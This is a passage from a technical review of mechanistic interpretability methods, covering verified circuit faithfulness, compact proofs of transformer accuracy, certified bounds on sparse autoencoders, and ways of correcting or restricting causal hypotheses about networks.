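$$\big\|C(x\mid\alpha)-G(x)\big\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every chosen image }x\text{ and every }\alpha\in A(Z),$$

where A(Z) contains every activation pattern that the outside components have when the full network processes some input in Z. Patching robustness is resample ablation with a continuous set of source inputs. All the outside components take their values from the same source, so the guarantee does not cover mixtures of several sources.

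Standard verifiers handle one network at a time, but both definitions compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore use a siamese encoding, which joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, the two halves share an input and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the circuit half processes x and the full half processes a varying input z. Extra connections copy the activations of components outside the circuit from the full half into the circuit half, and the verifier compares the circuit half's output with the precomputed output G(x). A version with three branches proves both properties together.

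For classifiers, the main experiments compare only the logit of the correct class, so a circuit can satisfy the bound and still predict a different class if another logit rises enough.

The region used for patching also affects how strict the test is. In the experiments, it surrounds the base image, so the outside components take their values from an image almost identical to the one the circuit processes. If the region shrank to a single point, the outside components would keep their normal values, and a circuit with no components would pass. On handwritten digits, certified circuits grew with the region, averaging 11.3 neurons when each pixel of the source image could differ by up to 0.005, 17.0 at 0.01 and 23.2 at 0.05. Resample ablation with an unrelated image is a much harsher test than any of these.

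### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The full network is trivially faithful to itself, so researchers also want a circuit to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four guarantees using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂.

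| Guarantee | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal. In the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃, removing either v₂ or v₃ alone changes the output, but removing both leaves it correct. A researcher who removes components one at a time would wrongly conclude that the circuit needs all three.

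The standard greedy method starts with the full network and makes a pass through the components, removing each one if the circuit stays faithful without it. Repeating these passes until no component can be removed gives local minimality and takes up to about n²/2 checks for n components. A binary search takes about log₂ n checks but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

A single greedy pass is enough for subset-minimality if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit that lacked some component c of the final one. When the greedy method tested c, the circuit without c still contained that smaller circuit, so it was faithful by monotonicity. The method would therefore have removed c, which contradicts c being in the final circuit.

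Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under two conditions. First, the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, with a patching region that contains the input region. Second, any combination of activations that components reach on different inputs in the patching region must also occur on a single input there. The second condition is strong, since two neurons that always have equal values violate it. Taking each neuron's value from a different input can give an unequal pair, which the network never produces.

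Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that no smaller circuit exists. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. If {A} and {B, C} are blocking sets, for example, a faithful circuit needs A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two components. Hadad and colleagues listed blocking sets of up to three neurons for 50 digit images and computed the smallest group containing at least one member of each set. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this group, and in some runs the greedy circuit was exactly the same size.

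### What certification costs on small vision networks

The main experiments compare two versions of the greedy method. The first checks faithfulness only on a batch of three images, and the second removes a component only after the verifier has proved that the circuit stays input-robust around all three. Hadad and colleagues built about 100 circuits per task with each version, then used the verifier to check the first version's circuits over the same regions around the images.

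| Task | Components in the network | Largest pixel change | Average circuit size, three images / proof | Three-image circuits that are robust | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
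| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits are robust by construction, and they are only slightly larger. The cheaper version takes under a second. (The layers of the MNIST network have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, which makes 34, although the paper also gives the total as 31.)

The low percentages show that three successful tests establish little about nearby images. But they do not show that a proof is the only remedy, because the faster version never tried a perturbed image. A greedy method that also ran a gradient search for bad perturbations might have found many of the same failures in far less time, though without a guarantee that it had found them all.

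The percentages also depend on the measure of error. For MNIST, 73% of the circuits found with less computation were robust when the test required half of the original margin between the top two classes, but only 6% were robust when no logit could change by more than 4. Certification becomes less informative over a larger region. When each pixel could change by 0.05, the proved MNIST circuits kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average and took 28 minutes to find.

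Hadad and colleagues compared the patching robustness of certified circuits with that of circuits found by setting the outside components to zero or to their average values. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by these substitutions were robust, depending on the task. These figures exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of the total for CIFAR-10. Finding one certified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 90 minutes.

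The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters. According to Hadad and colleagues, current verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. Each certified circuit also covers only three images and the inputs close to them, so another image of the same digit may need a different circuit.

### Compact proofs of average accuracy

A proof can cover all of a model's inputs if its conclusion is weaker. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a model's average accuracy. The models are one-layer transformers with a single attention head, trained to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The 151 trained models have an average accuracy of 99.92%.

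The simplest proof runs a model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences and counts the correct answers. Its bound is the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each additional integer in the sequence would multiply the number of cases by 64. At the other extreme, a proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. Gross and colleagues ask how much an explanation of the model can reduce the computation.

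Their explanation is that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect. This lets a shorter proof check only what they call pure sequences, which contain the largest number, the number in the last position (from which the model answers) and at most one other value.

A short calculation shows why pure sequences are enough when order has no effect at all. Take the sequence (5, 20, 37, 12) and some wrong answer. The model avoids this answer if its logit is below the logit for 37. The attention head computes a weighted average of the contributions from the four numbers, so multiplying the difference between the logits by the total weight turns it into a sum with one term for each number. The model is right if this sum is negative for every wrong answer. With g for the terms,

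$$g(5)+g(20)+g(37)+g(12)=\tfrac12\big[2g(5)+g(37)+g(12)\big]+\tfrac12\big[2g(20)+g(37)+g(12)\big].$$

The brackets are the sums for (5, 5, 37, 12) and (20, 20, 37, 12). If the model is right on both pure sequences, both brackets are negative, so the model is also right on the original. Fewer than 64³ = 262,144 combinations of largest, last and other number cover all 16.8 million sequences.

In the real models, order has a small effect. When Gross and colleagues removed its influence on attention, average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%. An ordinary ablation test would end with this result. A proof must also cover any sequences on which the effect could be harmful, so this one assumes the most damaging order for each combination.

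Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. In general, it replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with its worst possible value. Let N(t) be the set of values that the unexplained part could have on the sequence t. The bound then has the form

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\min_{\nu\in N(t)}\mathbf 1\{\text{the answer to }t\text{ is right when the unexplained part is }\nu\}\Big].$$

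The minimum assumes the worst case for the unexplained part, but the expectation still averages over inputs. With a proved accuracy of 95.31%, the model could still be wrong on up to 4.69% of sequences, or about 787,000, and the bound does not limit how wrong those answers are. The theorem bounds the model's performance, not its agreement with the explanation. A bad explanation gives a low but still valid bound, because the general argument holds for any weights.

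### The trade between length and tightness

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives average results for five of them. "Low-rank" means that the proof keeps the dominant pattern in a matrix and treats the rest as unexplained.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check pure sequences (cubic) | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
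| Avoid listing all three-number combinations (sub-cubic) | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the exhaustive one and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts operations by another factor of about 16 but loosens the bound by a further 25 points. The low-rank proofs save no further operations on these small models, but some of their operation counts would grow more slowly in a larger model.

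The losses are large even where the explanation looks excellent. In the matrix of attention scores, the dominant pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But a low-rank proof guaranteed only 28.4% accuracy with a simple, general bound on the remainder, compared with 67.5% with a more careful bound on the same remainder.

The main difficulty is that the worst-case effects of unexplained parts add up, even when each is small. Suppose that the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 5 on 70% of sequences and a lead of 2 on the rest, and that each unexplained part can reduce the lead by at most 0.8. With two unexplained parts, the worst total reduction is 1.6, so the proof covers every sequence. With three, it is 2.4, which is more than the smaller lead, so the proved accuracy falls to 70%. This happens even if the three parts nearly cancel on every real input and the model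 never makes a mistake. Gross and colleagues consider this the key obstacle to compact proofs for larger models. They also find that more faithful explanations tend to give tighter bounds, but a researcher cannot tell from a low bound alone whether the explanation is wrong or the remainder is hard to bound.

Later authors have used proofs of this kind to choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case, raised by Wu and colleagues, in which two research teams studying the same algorithmic task proposed seemingly valid but incompatible mechanisms for the same model. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), Wu and colleagues, who include Jaburi and Gross, then extended the proof-based approach to networks trained on such tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods against criteria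 from the philosophy of science and consider compact proofs promising because the proofs take many of those criteria into account.

### Replacement networks for language models

Ladner and Althoff apply verification to language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, one layer at a time. They test hypotheses from replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a model using features that people can interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts a layer's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and reconstructs the activations from them. A transcoder has the same structure but imitates the output of a multilayer perceptron. Researchers label each feature according to the texts that activate it and read the active labels as a description of what the model is computing, which is justified only if the replacement network matches the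 model.

Researchers usually check the match on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff checked whether the match and the features survive paraphrasing. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with many meanings in each, and recorded the model's activations at that word. They changed the earlier part of the sentence in three ways. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a dictionary synonym, a medium one replaces every content word before the chosen word, and in a major one, a language model rewrites the sentence.

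For each sentence and layer, they recorded the lowest and highest value of every activation across the paraphrases. These ranges define a box, and a gradient search looks for the point in the box where the 20 strongest features differ most from those for the original sentence. The table gives the overlap between the two lists of 20, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 0.54 means about 14 of the 20 features remain and 0.13 means between four and five do.

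| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
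| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A stronger search might reduce these figures further. The figures also do not measure the effect of any particular paraphrase. The box contains every combination of activation values within the recorded ranges, including combinations that no sentence produces, and the search can select one of those. The dispute over off-distribution activations therefore applies to these results too.

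### δ-equivalence and its two bounds

Stable features are no proof of a faithful replacement network. As Ladner and Althoff point out, an SAE that always activates the same features would have perfect overlap and reveal nothing about the model. They therefore bound the mismatch itself. A replacement network is δ-equivalent to its layer on a set of activations 𝓗 if, for every h in 𝓗,

$$\|h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\qquad\text{or, for a transcoder,}\qquad\|\mathrm{MLP}(h)-\mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta.$$

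The norm is the largest difference in any single coordinate, MLP is the multilayer perceptron, and TC is the transcoder. As in the siamese encoding, the verifier receives a combined network that computes the difference.

The smallest δ for which this holds, δ*, is the worst-case error over the set. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so Ladner and Althoff compute lower and upper bounds. A gradient search finds a point with a large mismatch, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, they use the verifier to try to prove a given δ, halve δ after each success and double it after each failure, and then narrow the range between the largest δ that failed and the smallest δ that was proved. They allow at most 12 queries of 10 seconds each. The median time for one sentence and one layer was about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

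The gap between the lower and upper bounds shows how much remains unknown. In an early layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE's median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 under minor paraphrases, and 0.187 and 1.935 under major ones. This SAE keeps only its 32 strongest features and sets the others to zero. For the larger box, the verifier could not determine whether 131,037 of the 131,072 features would be kept, so it had to allow for the worst selection.

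For GPT-2's SAE, Ladner and Althoff proved a typical gap of less than 1 in an early layer, which is similar to how much paraphrasing changes the model's own activations there. The upper and lower bounds both rise in later layers. A looser proof could explain the rising upper bound, but the lower bound comes from mismatches that the search found, so the replacement does get worse with depth, at least somewhere in the boxes.

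### Training a replacement network for verification

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for GPT-2's layer 6. During training, their method computes a shape that contains the reconstruction error over a whole box and penalises the shape's size. Retraining reduced the certified bound by about 90%. The gradient search also found smaller mismatches, so the improvement is not only due to the network becoming easier to analyse.

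The remaining gap is still large. With the default settings, the median certified bound after retraining was about 50, although the boxes themselves have a median radius of only 0.69. The benefit also depends on the size of the box, as a comparison with the same radius for every sentence shows:

| Radius of the box | Median certified bound, original SAE | After retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
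| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 | +177% |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 | −41% |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 | −70% |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 | −65% |

Retraining almost tripled the bound for the smallest box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to a trade-off between accuracy on the original sentence and robustness to changes. A researcher who only needs to interpret ordinary sentences may therefore be better off with the original SAE.

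Retraining did little to make the features more stable. The verifier can prove that a feature stays among the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features could exceed its lowest value in the box. Only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test after retraining. The others may also stay, but the verifier did not prove it. The retrained SAE had an average of 13.9 active features per sentence, down from 74.4, so its top 20 will often include inactive features.

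Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to GPT-2, which changes its next-word prediction on 21% of minor paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement network should show different features. But the model keeps its prediction on the other 79%, and the box contains activations that no paraphrase produces, so the model's fragility probably explains only part of the low number.

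The certificates also do not cover every paraphrase of a sentence. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from recorded activations, without propagating a set of inputs through the model. A paraphrase they did not try could produce activations outside the box, where the bound does not apply. Propagating the inputs through the attention layers and perceptrons is possible, but the resulting sets often become too large to be useful. Ladner and Althoff instead propose proving that every output of one block lies in the next block's box, which would link the separate certificates into one for the whole model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for this.

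## Using failures to correct or narrow a hypothesis

A counterexample refutes a hypothesis as stated, but it can also point to a better one. In the digit adder, every failed swap combines an input that begins with two nines and an input that does not. A researcher who notices this pattern has four options:

- Reject the idea that the network adds a and b first, and look for another algorithm.
- Keep the algorithm but change the map, so that S is the sum of the site and the bypass.
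- Add a variable. The site then stores a + b, except that it stores 17 for two nines, and the new variable, mapped to the bypass, is 1 for two nines and 0 otherwise.
- Keep the original hypothesis but restrict it to the 990 inputs that do not begin with two nines.

The new map and the added variable both account exactly for all 1,000 inputs. The restricted hypothesis passes every swap between its 990 inputs, but it leaves out the other ten inputs and the bypass.

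### Correcting a hypothesis in steps

An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model repeat earlier text. In a story about a family called Dursley, when the model reaches "Durs" again, the head attends to the "ley" that followed it last time and makes "ley" more likely. Like other attention heads, it compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and copies values from the positions that match. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested a simple account of two such heads in a two-layer model, in which queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and keys depend only on a head that attends to the previous token.

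The researchers scored each version by how much of the heads' contribution to the loss survived scrubbing. At 0%, the heads might as well process an unrelated text (a loss of 0.213), and at 100%, the model performs as usual (0.160). Testing the claims separately gave 90% for the values, 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries, so the account of the queries needed the most work. Testing all three together gave 35%. The researchers then revised the account four times:

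| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original account | 35% |
| Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Stop scrubbing the previous-token head and the heads that attend to copies of the current token | 91% |
| Return to the 76% version, but for queries treat the heads that attend to copies as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

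They deliberately moved from 91% to 86% because the last version makes more specific claims. A researcher can always raise the score by scrubbing less, which amounts to claiming less. They also used the score to guide the revisions, so the final 86% is not an independent test of the hypothesis.

### Adding variables to the positional hypothesis

A language model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" can answer "Who loves pie?" The positional hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the right pair in the list and takes the answer from there. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this hypothesis works near the start and end of a list of 20 groups but explains only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle.

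They also considered a lexical variable, which stores the word in the question, and a reflexive variable, which stores a pointer to the answer itself. To separate the three, they chose bases and sources for which each variable predicts a different answer. Suppose the base lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The source lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. If the swap transfers the position (second), the model should answer "jam". If it transfers the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it transfers the pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If it transfers nothing relevant, the answer remains "tea".

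The corrected hypothesis combines all three variables in a score for each group i:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three variables point to. The position variable contributes a bell curve whose width σ depends on i_P, because the model often confuses neighbouring groups in the middle of the list. The other two variables each contribute to a single group.

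Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. They fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations and kept the rest for validation and testing. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the similarity between predicted and actual answers in Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.44 for the position alone to 0.95 for all three variables. Treating all 20 answers as equally likely scores 0.50, which is better than the original position-only hypothesis. With only 44 fitted parameters and 5,600 combinations to fit them on, overfitting is unlikely to explain the gain. But the comparison uses the average distribution over 150 swaps, so errors on individual swaps can cancel. Adding long stretches of filler text between the groups also changed the balance between the variables and reduced the lexical variable's influence, so the fitted weights may not suit much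 longer texts.

### The interchangeability graph

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the weak middle positions by plotting the results for each position. Li and colleagues developed a method that searches for such patterns without requiring researchers to specify where to look. They make each input a node in a graph and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs. A set of inputs that are all connected to each other, called a clique, is a region where no tested swap fails.

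For the digit adder, the graph splits into two unconnected cliques, one containing the 990 ordinary inputs and the other containing the ten that begin with two nines. Within the group of ten, S is always 18 and the site always holds 17, so no swap changes anything. The hypothesis passes these swaps, but so would a hypothesis that mapped S to a site with no influence on the output.

Geiger and colleagues had already searched for cliques in their 2021 paper to find the inputs on which a proposed algorithm matched the language model BERT. They required at least one impactful swap in each clique, which rules out groups like the ten inputs above, and they limited the rest of their analysis to the inputs in the clique. Pîslar and colleagues consider the search for perfect cliques too rigid because a single failed swap is enough to exclude an input.

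Finding the largest clique is also NP-hard, so Li and colleagues look for sets in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. They run a greedy search from each of the ten inputs with the most connections. At each step, the search adds the input that leaves the set most densely connected, and it stops when any addition would bring the share of connected pairs below 98%. They call the largest resulting set a bucket, remove it from the graph, and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

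This tolerance can hide a rare defect. The digit adder has 499,500 pairs of different inputs, and 9,900 of them are unconnected, so 98.02% are connected. The search would put all 1,000 inputs into one bucket and find no boundary. A researcher who cares about rare failures has to use a stricter threshold or examine the unconnected pairs inside each bucket.

### Recovering an algorithm from its output

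Li and colleagues first tried the method on a task with a known formula. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to read six tokens and output the truth value of

$$o_5=(o_1\land o_2)\lor o_3,$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ records whether two of the tokens are the same or different. The formula (o₁ ∨ o₃) ∧ (o₂ ∨ o₃) always gives the same answers, so the model's accuracy of 99.7% does not show which one it uses.

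They began with a deliberately incomplete hypothesis whose only variable is the output, o₅. DAS found an almost perfect match at the last position, as expected, but it also found an earlier site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. In the earlier site's main bucket, o₁ ∧ o₂ was false for most inputs. For these inputs o₅ equals o₃, so a site that carries only o₃ seems to carry the whole output.

We can check whether this explains the score. If the site carries only o₃, a swapped network outputs "true" when o₁ ∧ o₂ is true in the base or o₃ is true in the source. The hypothesis predicts the source's own output. With o₁, o₂ and o₃ independent and each true half the time, the results are:

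| Where o₁ ∧ o₂ is true | Share of swaps | Share of these that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| In neither input | 56.25% | 100% |
| In both inputs | 6.25% | 100% |
| In one of the two | 37.5% | 50% (when o₃ is true in the source) |

The expected IIA is 81.25%, close to the measured 0.78. The failures occur only when the value of o₁ ∧ o₂ differs between the inputs, which suggests adding it to the hypothesis as a variable, o₄. (When it is true in both inputs, the output is always "true", so those swaps succeed whatever the site carries.)

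Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure for o₄. DAS found one site that matched o₄ almost perfectly and an earlier site, in layer 5, that matched it partially. The main bucket at the earlier site contained only inputs with o₁ false, so they split o₄ into o₁ and o₂. They had now recovered the whole formula, starting from the output alone. The separate site for o₄ supports this formula over the equivalent one. A separate search placed o₃ at the layer 7 site where they had started, as the calculation above assumes.

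The graph groups the inputs, but someone still has to recognise what each group has in common. Here the researchers knew the formula, so they could check the buckets against o₁, o₂ and o₃. Li and colleagues describe their method as a structured search over possible programs and acknowledge that it depends on a prior description of the task.

To find out whether the boundary holds beyond the tested inputs, they trained classifiers to predict an input's bucket. One classifier received the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃, and another received SAE features from the model's activations. Both predicted the buckets of unseen inputs well and mostly agreed with each other.

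### Entity binding and factual recall

Li and colleagues next returned to the positional hypothesis, using lists of ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer". They sampled 512 prompts that Gemma 2 2B answered correctly and tested every pair, of which only 24% were connected. The main bucket contained mostly questions about the first three groups and the last one, while the other contained mostly questions about the six groups in between. Li and colleagues had thus found the weakness in the middle of the list without scoring each position separately.

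The classifiers can turn this boundary into a condition that new inputs can be checked against. One classifier used only the position of the group in question, and the other used SAE features.

| Inputs | Connected pairs | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| All correctly answered prompts | 24% | between 24% and 62% |
| Prompts selected by position | 81% | 90% |
| Prompts selected by SAE features | 97% | 98% |

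The range in the first row follows from the share of connected pairs, since one or both swaps fail in every unconnected pair. The higher scores in the last row suggest that position alone does not determine where the hypothesis works. A fair comparison needs the share of prompts that each classifier accepts, because a stricter classifier could score higher by accepting fewer. The SAE condition is harder to understand than "the first three groups or the last". Both classifiers were tested on new prompts from the same template, so the boundary may be different for other kinds of text.

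In the third experiment, Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to search Llama 3.1 8B for a set of directions that encodes the language spoken in a city but not its country, continent or time zone. On new inputs, the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were connected. The graph contained one dense bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The IIA for the remaining cities was very low. A classifier based on SAE features predicted the right bucket for 90% of unseen inputs.

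The rise from 14.3% to 98% is weak evidence for the hypothesis. If both cities are English-speaking, the hypothesis predicts that the swap will leave the answer as "English", but directions with no influence on the answer would pass that test too. Such directions would also fail between cities with different languages, much as the directions here did. Limiting the hypothesis to English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities does not make it correct either, because swaps between the two groups mostly fail. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions do not represent language in general. The buckets helped diagnose the failure, but the hypothesis should be rejected.

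### Rescuing a hypothesis by shrinking its domain

If researchers may exclude any input on which a hypothesis fails, they can rescue every hypothesis that predicts at least one ordinary output correctly. In the extreme case, they keep a single input, so the test can only swap that input with itself, which changes nothing. Excluding every failure reduces the claim to saying that the hypothesis holds wherever it holds, which cannot be falsified. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes falsifiability part of its definition of the field.

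Even a fairly large region of perfect agreement can be due to chance. Suppose we have n inputs and connect each pair at random with probability p. The expected number of cliques with k inputs is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k(k-1)/2}.$$

For 512 inputs and p = ½, we expect about 76 cliques of 13 inputs. A researcher could present any of them as a region in which all 78 pairs pass in both directions, even though the graph is pure noise. No rule learned from such a clique would predict which new inputs pass, so testing on new inputs exposes the problem.

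A restricted hypothesis can also pass every test in its domain and still describe the wrong mechanism. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and copies x₁ to an internal unit and then to the output, ignoring x₂. A false hypothesis, restricted to the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), is that the network copies x₂ instead. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal on both inputs, the unit always holds the predicted value, and setting it to 0 or 1 always has the predicted effect. But on the input (1, 0), which is outside the domain, the hypothesis predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

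The hypothesis can be narrowed to inputs where x₁ = x₂. Networks often learn methods that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, so an explanation of typical behaviour needs a condition of this kind. The narrowed hypothesis is safe to use for predictions because they are all correct, but it is still wrong about the mechanism. On (1, 1), the output is 1 because of x₁, whereas according to the hypothesis it is 1 because of x₂. To find the mechanism, an experimenter has to change x₁ and x₂ separately, which means testing inputs where they differ.

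Tests inside a domain cannot guarantee anything outside it, for the same reason that a sample cannot bound the largest error. Extending the hypothesis to new inputs therefore requires further tests or an assumption about how the network behaves on them.

### Combining hypotheses that cover different inputs

Instead of abandoning the inputs that a hypothesis fails to explain, a researcher can look for another hypothesis that explains them. Pîslar and colleagues divide the inputs into groups and assign a different simple algorithm to each. When a network adds three numbers, for example, one algorithm might add the first two numbers first for some inputs, and another might start with the last two for others. Inputs that no such algorithm explains go to the trivial hypothesis, which makes no claim about intermediate steps. The strength of the combination is the share of inputs that the other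 algorithms explain:

$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial hypothesis}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

To form the groups, they set a minimum IIA and run a greedy search on a graph for each algorithm. A pair counts as 0, ½ or 1 depending on whether neither, one or both of its swaps succeed. The algorithm that can explain the most inputs at the required IIA is assigned those inputs, and the search continues with the rest.

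They tested this on a GPT-2 Small model fine-tuned to evaluate short logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. When they required an IIA of 100%, single algorithms explained at most half of the inputs. One combination explained 75%, and another raised the share from below 50% to 88%. The gain disappeared when they accepted an IIA of 80%, because each algorithm could then explain every input on its own. In a three-number addition task, combinations also explained more inputs than single algorithms when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%.

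These gains are in coverage at a fixed accuracy. That accuracy is measured only on swaps between inputs in the same group, which can leave out the swaps that fail. If we split the digit adder's inputs into the groups of 990 and ten, the original false hypothesis has an IIA of 100% in both groups, and all its failures are swaps between them. Anyone who reports a combination should therefore also report the results of swaps across groups.

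The search also produces a list of inputs for each algorithm, but no rule explaining why the network would treat them differently. With only 64 inputs, a complete list is enough to show where each algorithm works. A language model has too many possible inputs to list, so the combination would need a condition that someone can check on a new input, like those Li and colleagues' classifiers provide.

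### Stating and testing the restriction

The study of induction heads shows how to restrict a hypothesis before testing it. The researchers used only texts whose last token was on a list of tokens after which induction tends to help. They selected these texts without looking at the next token or checking whether induction helped in that text, so anyone can tell in advance whether a new text falls within the claim. They point out that testing only these texts is equivalent to making no claim about the others.

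When the restriction comes from observed failures, as in bucketing, researchers can state it only after the first round of tests, but they can still write it down before a second round and test it on inputs they didn't use to find it. If they compare several conditions and keep the one that looks best, they also have to divide the permitted chance of error among those conditions, as Asiaee suggests, just as they would when trying many hypotheses.

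The scores before and after the restriction are averages over different sets of inputs, so a higher score afterward does not mean that the hypothesis has become more accurate. Both scores are needed, along with the share of inputs that the condition covers. The condition covers a smaller share of swaps, since both the base and the source have to meet it. If questions are spread evenly over the ten positions in the entity-binding task, a positional hypothesis restricted to the first three groups and the last covers 40% of the inputs but only 16% of the swaps.
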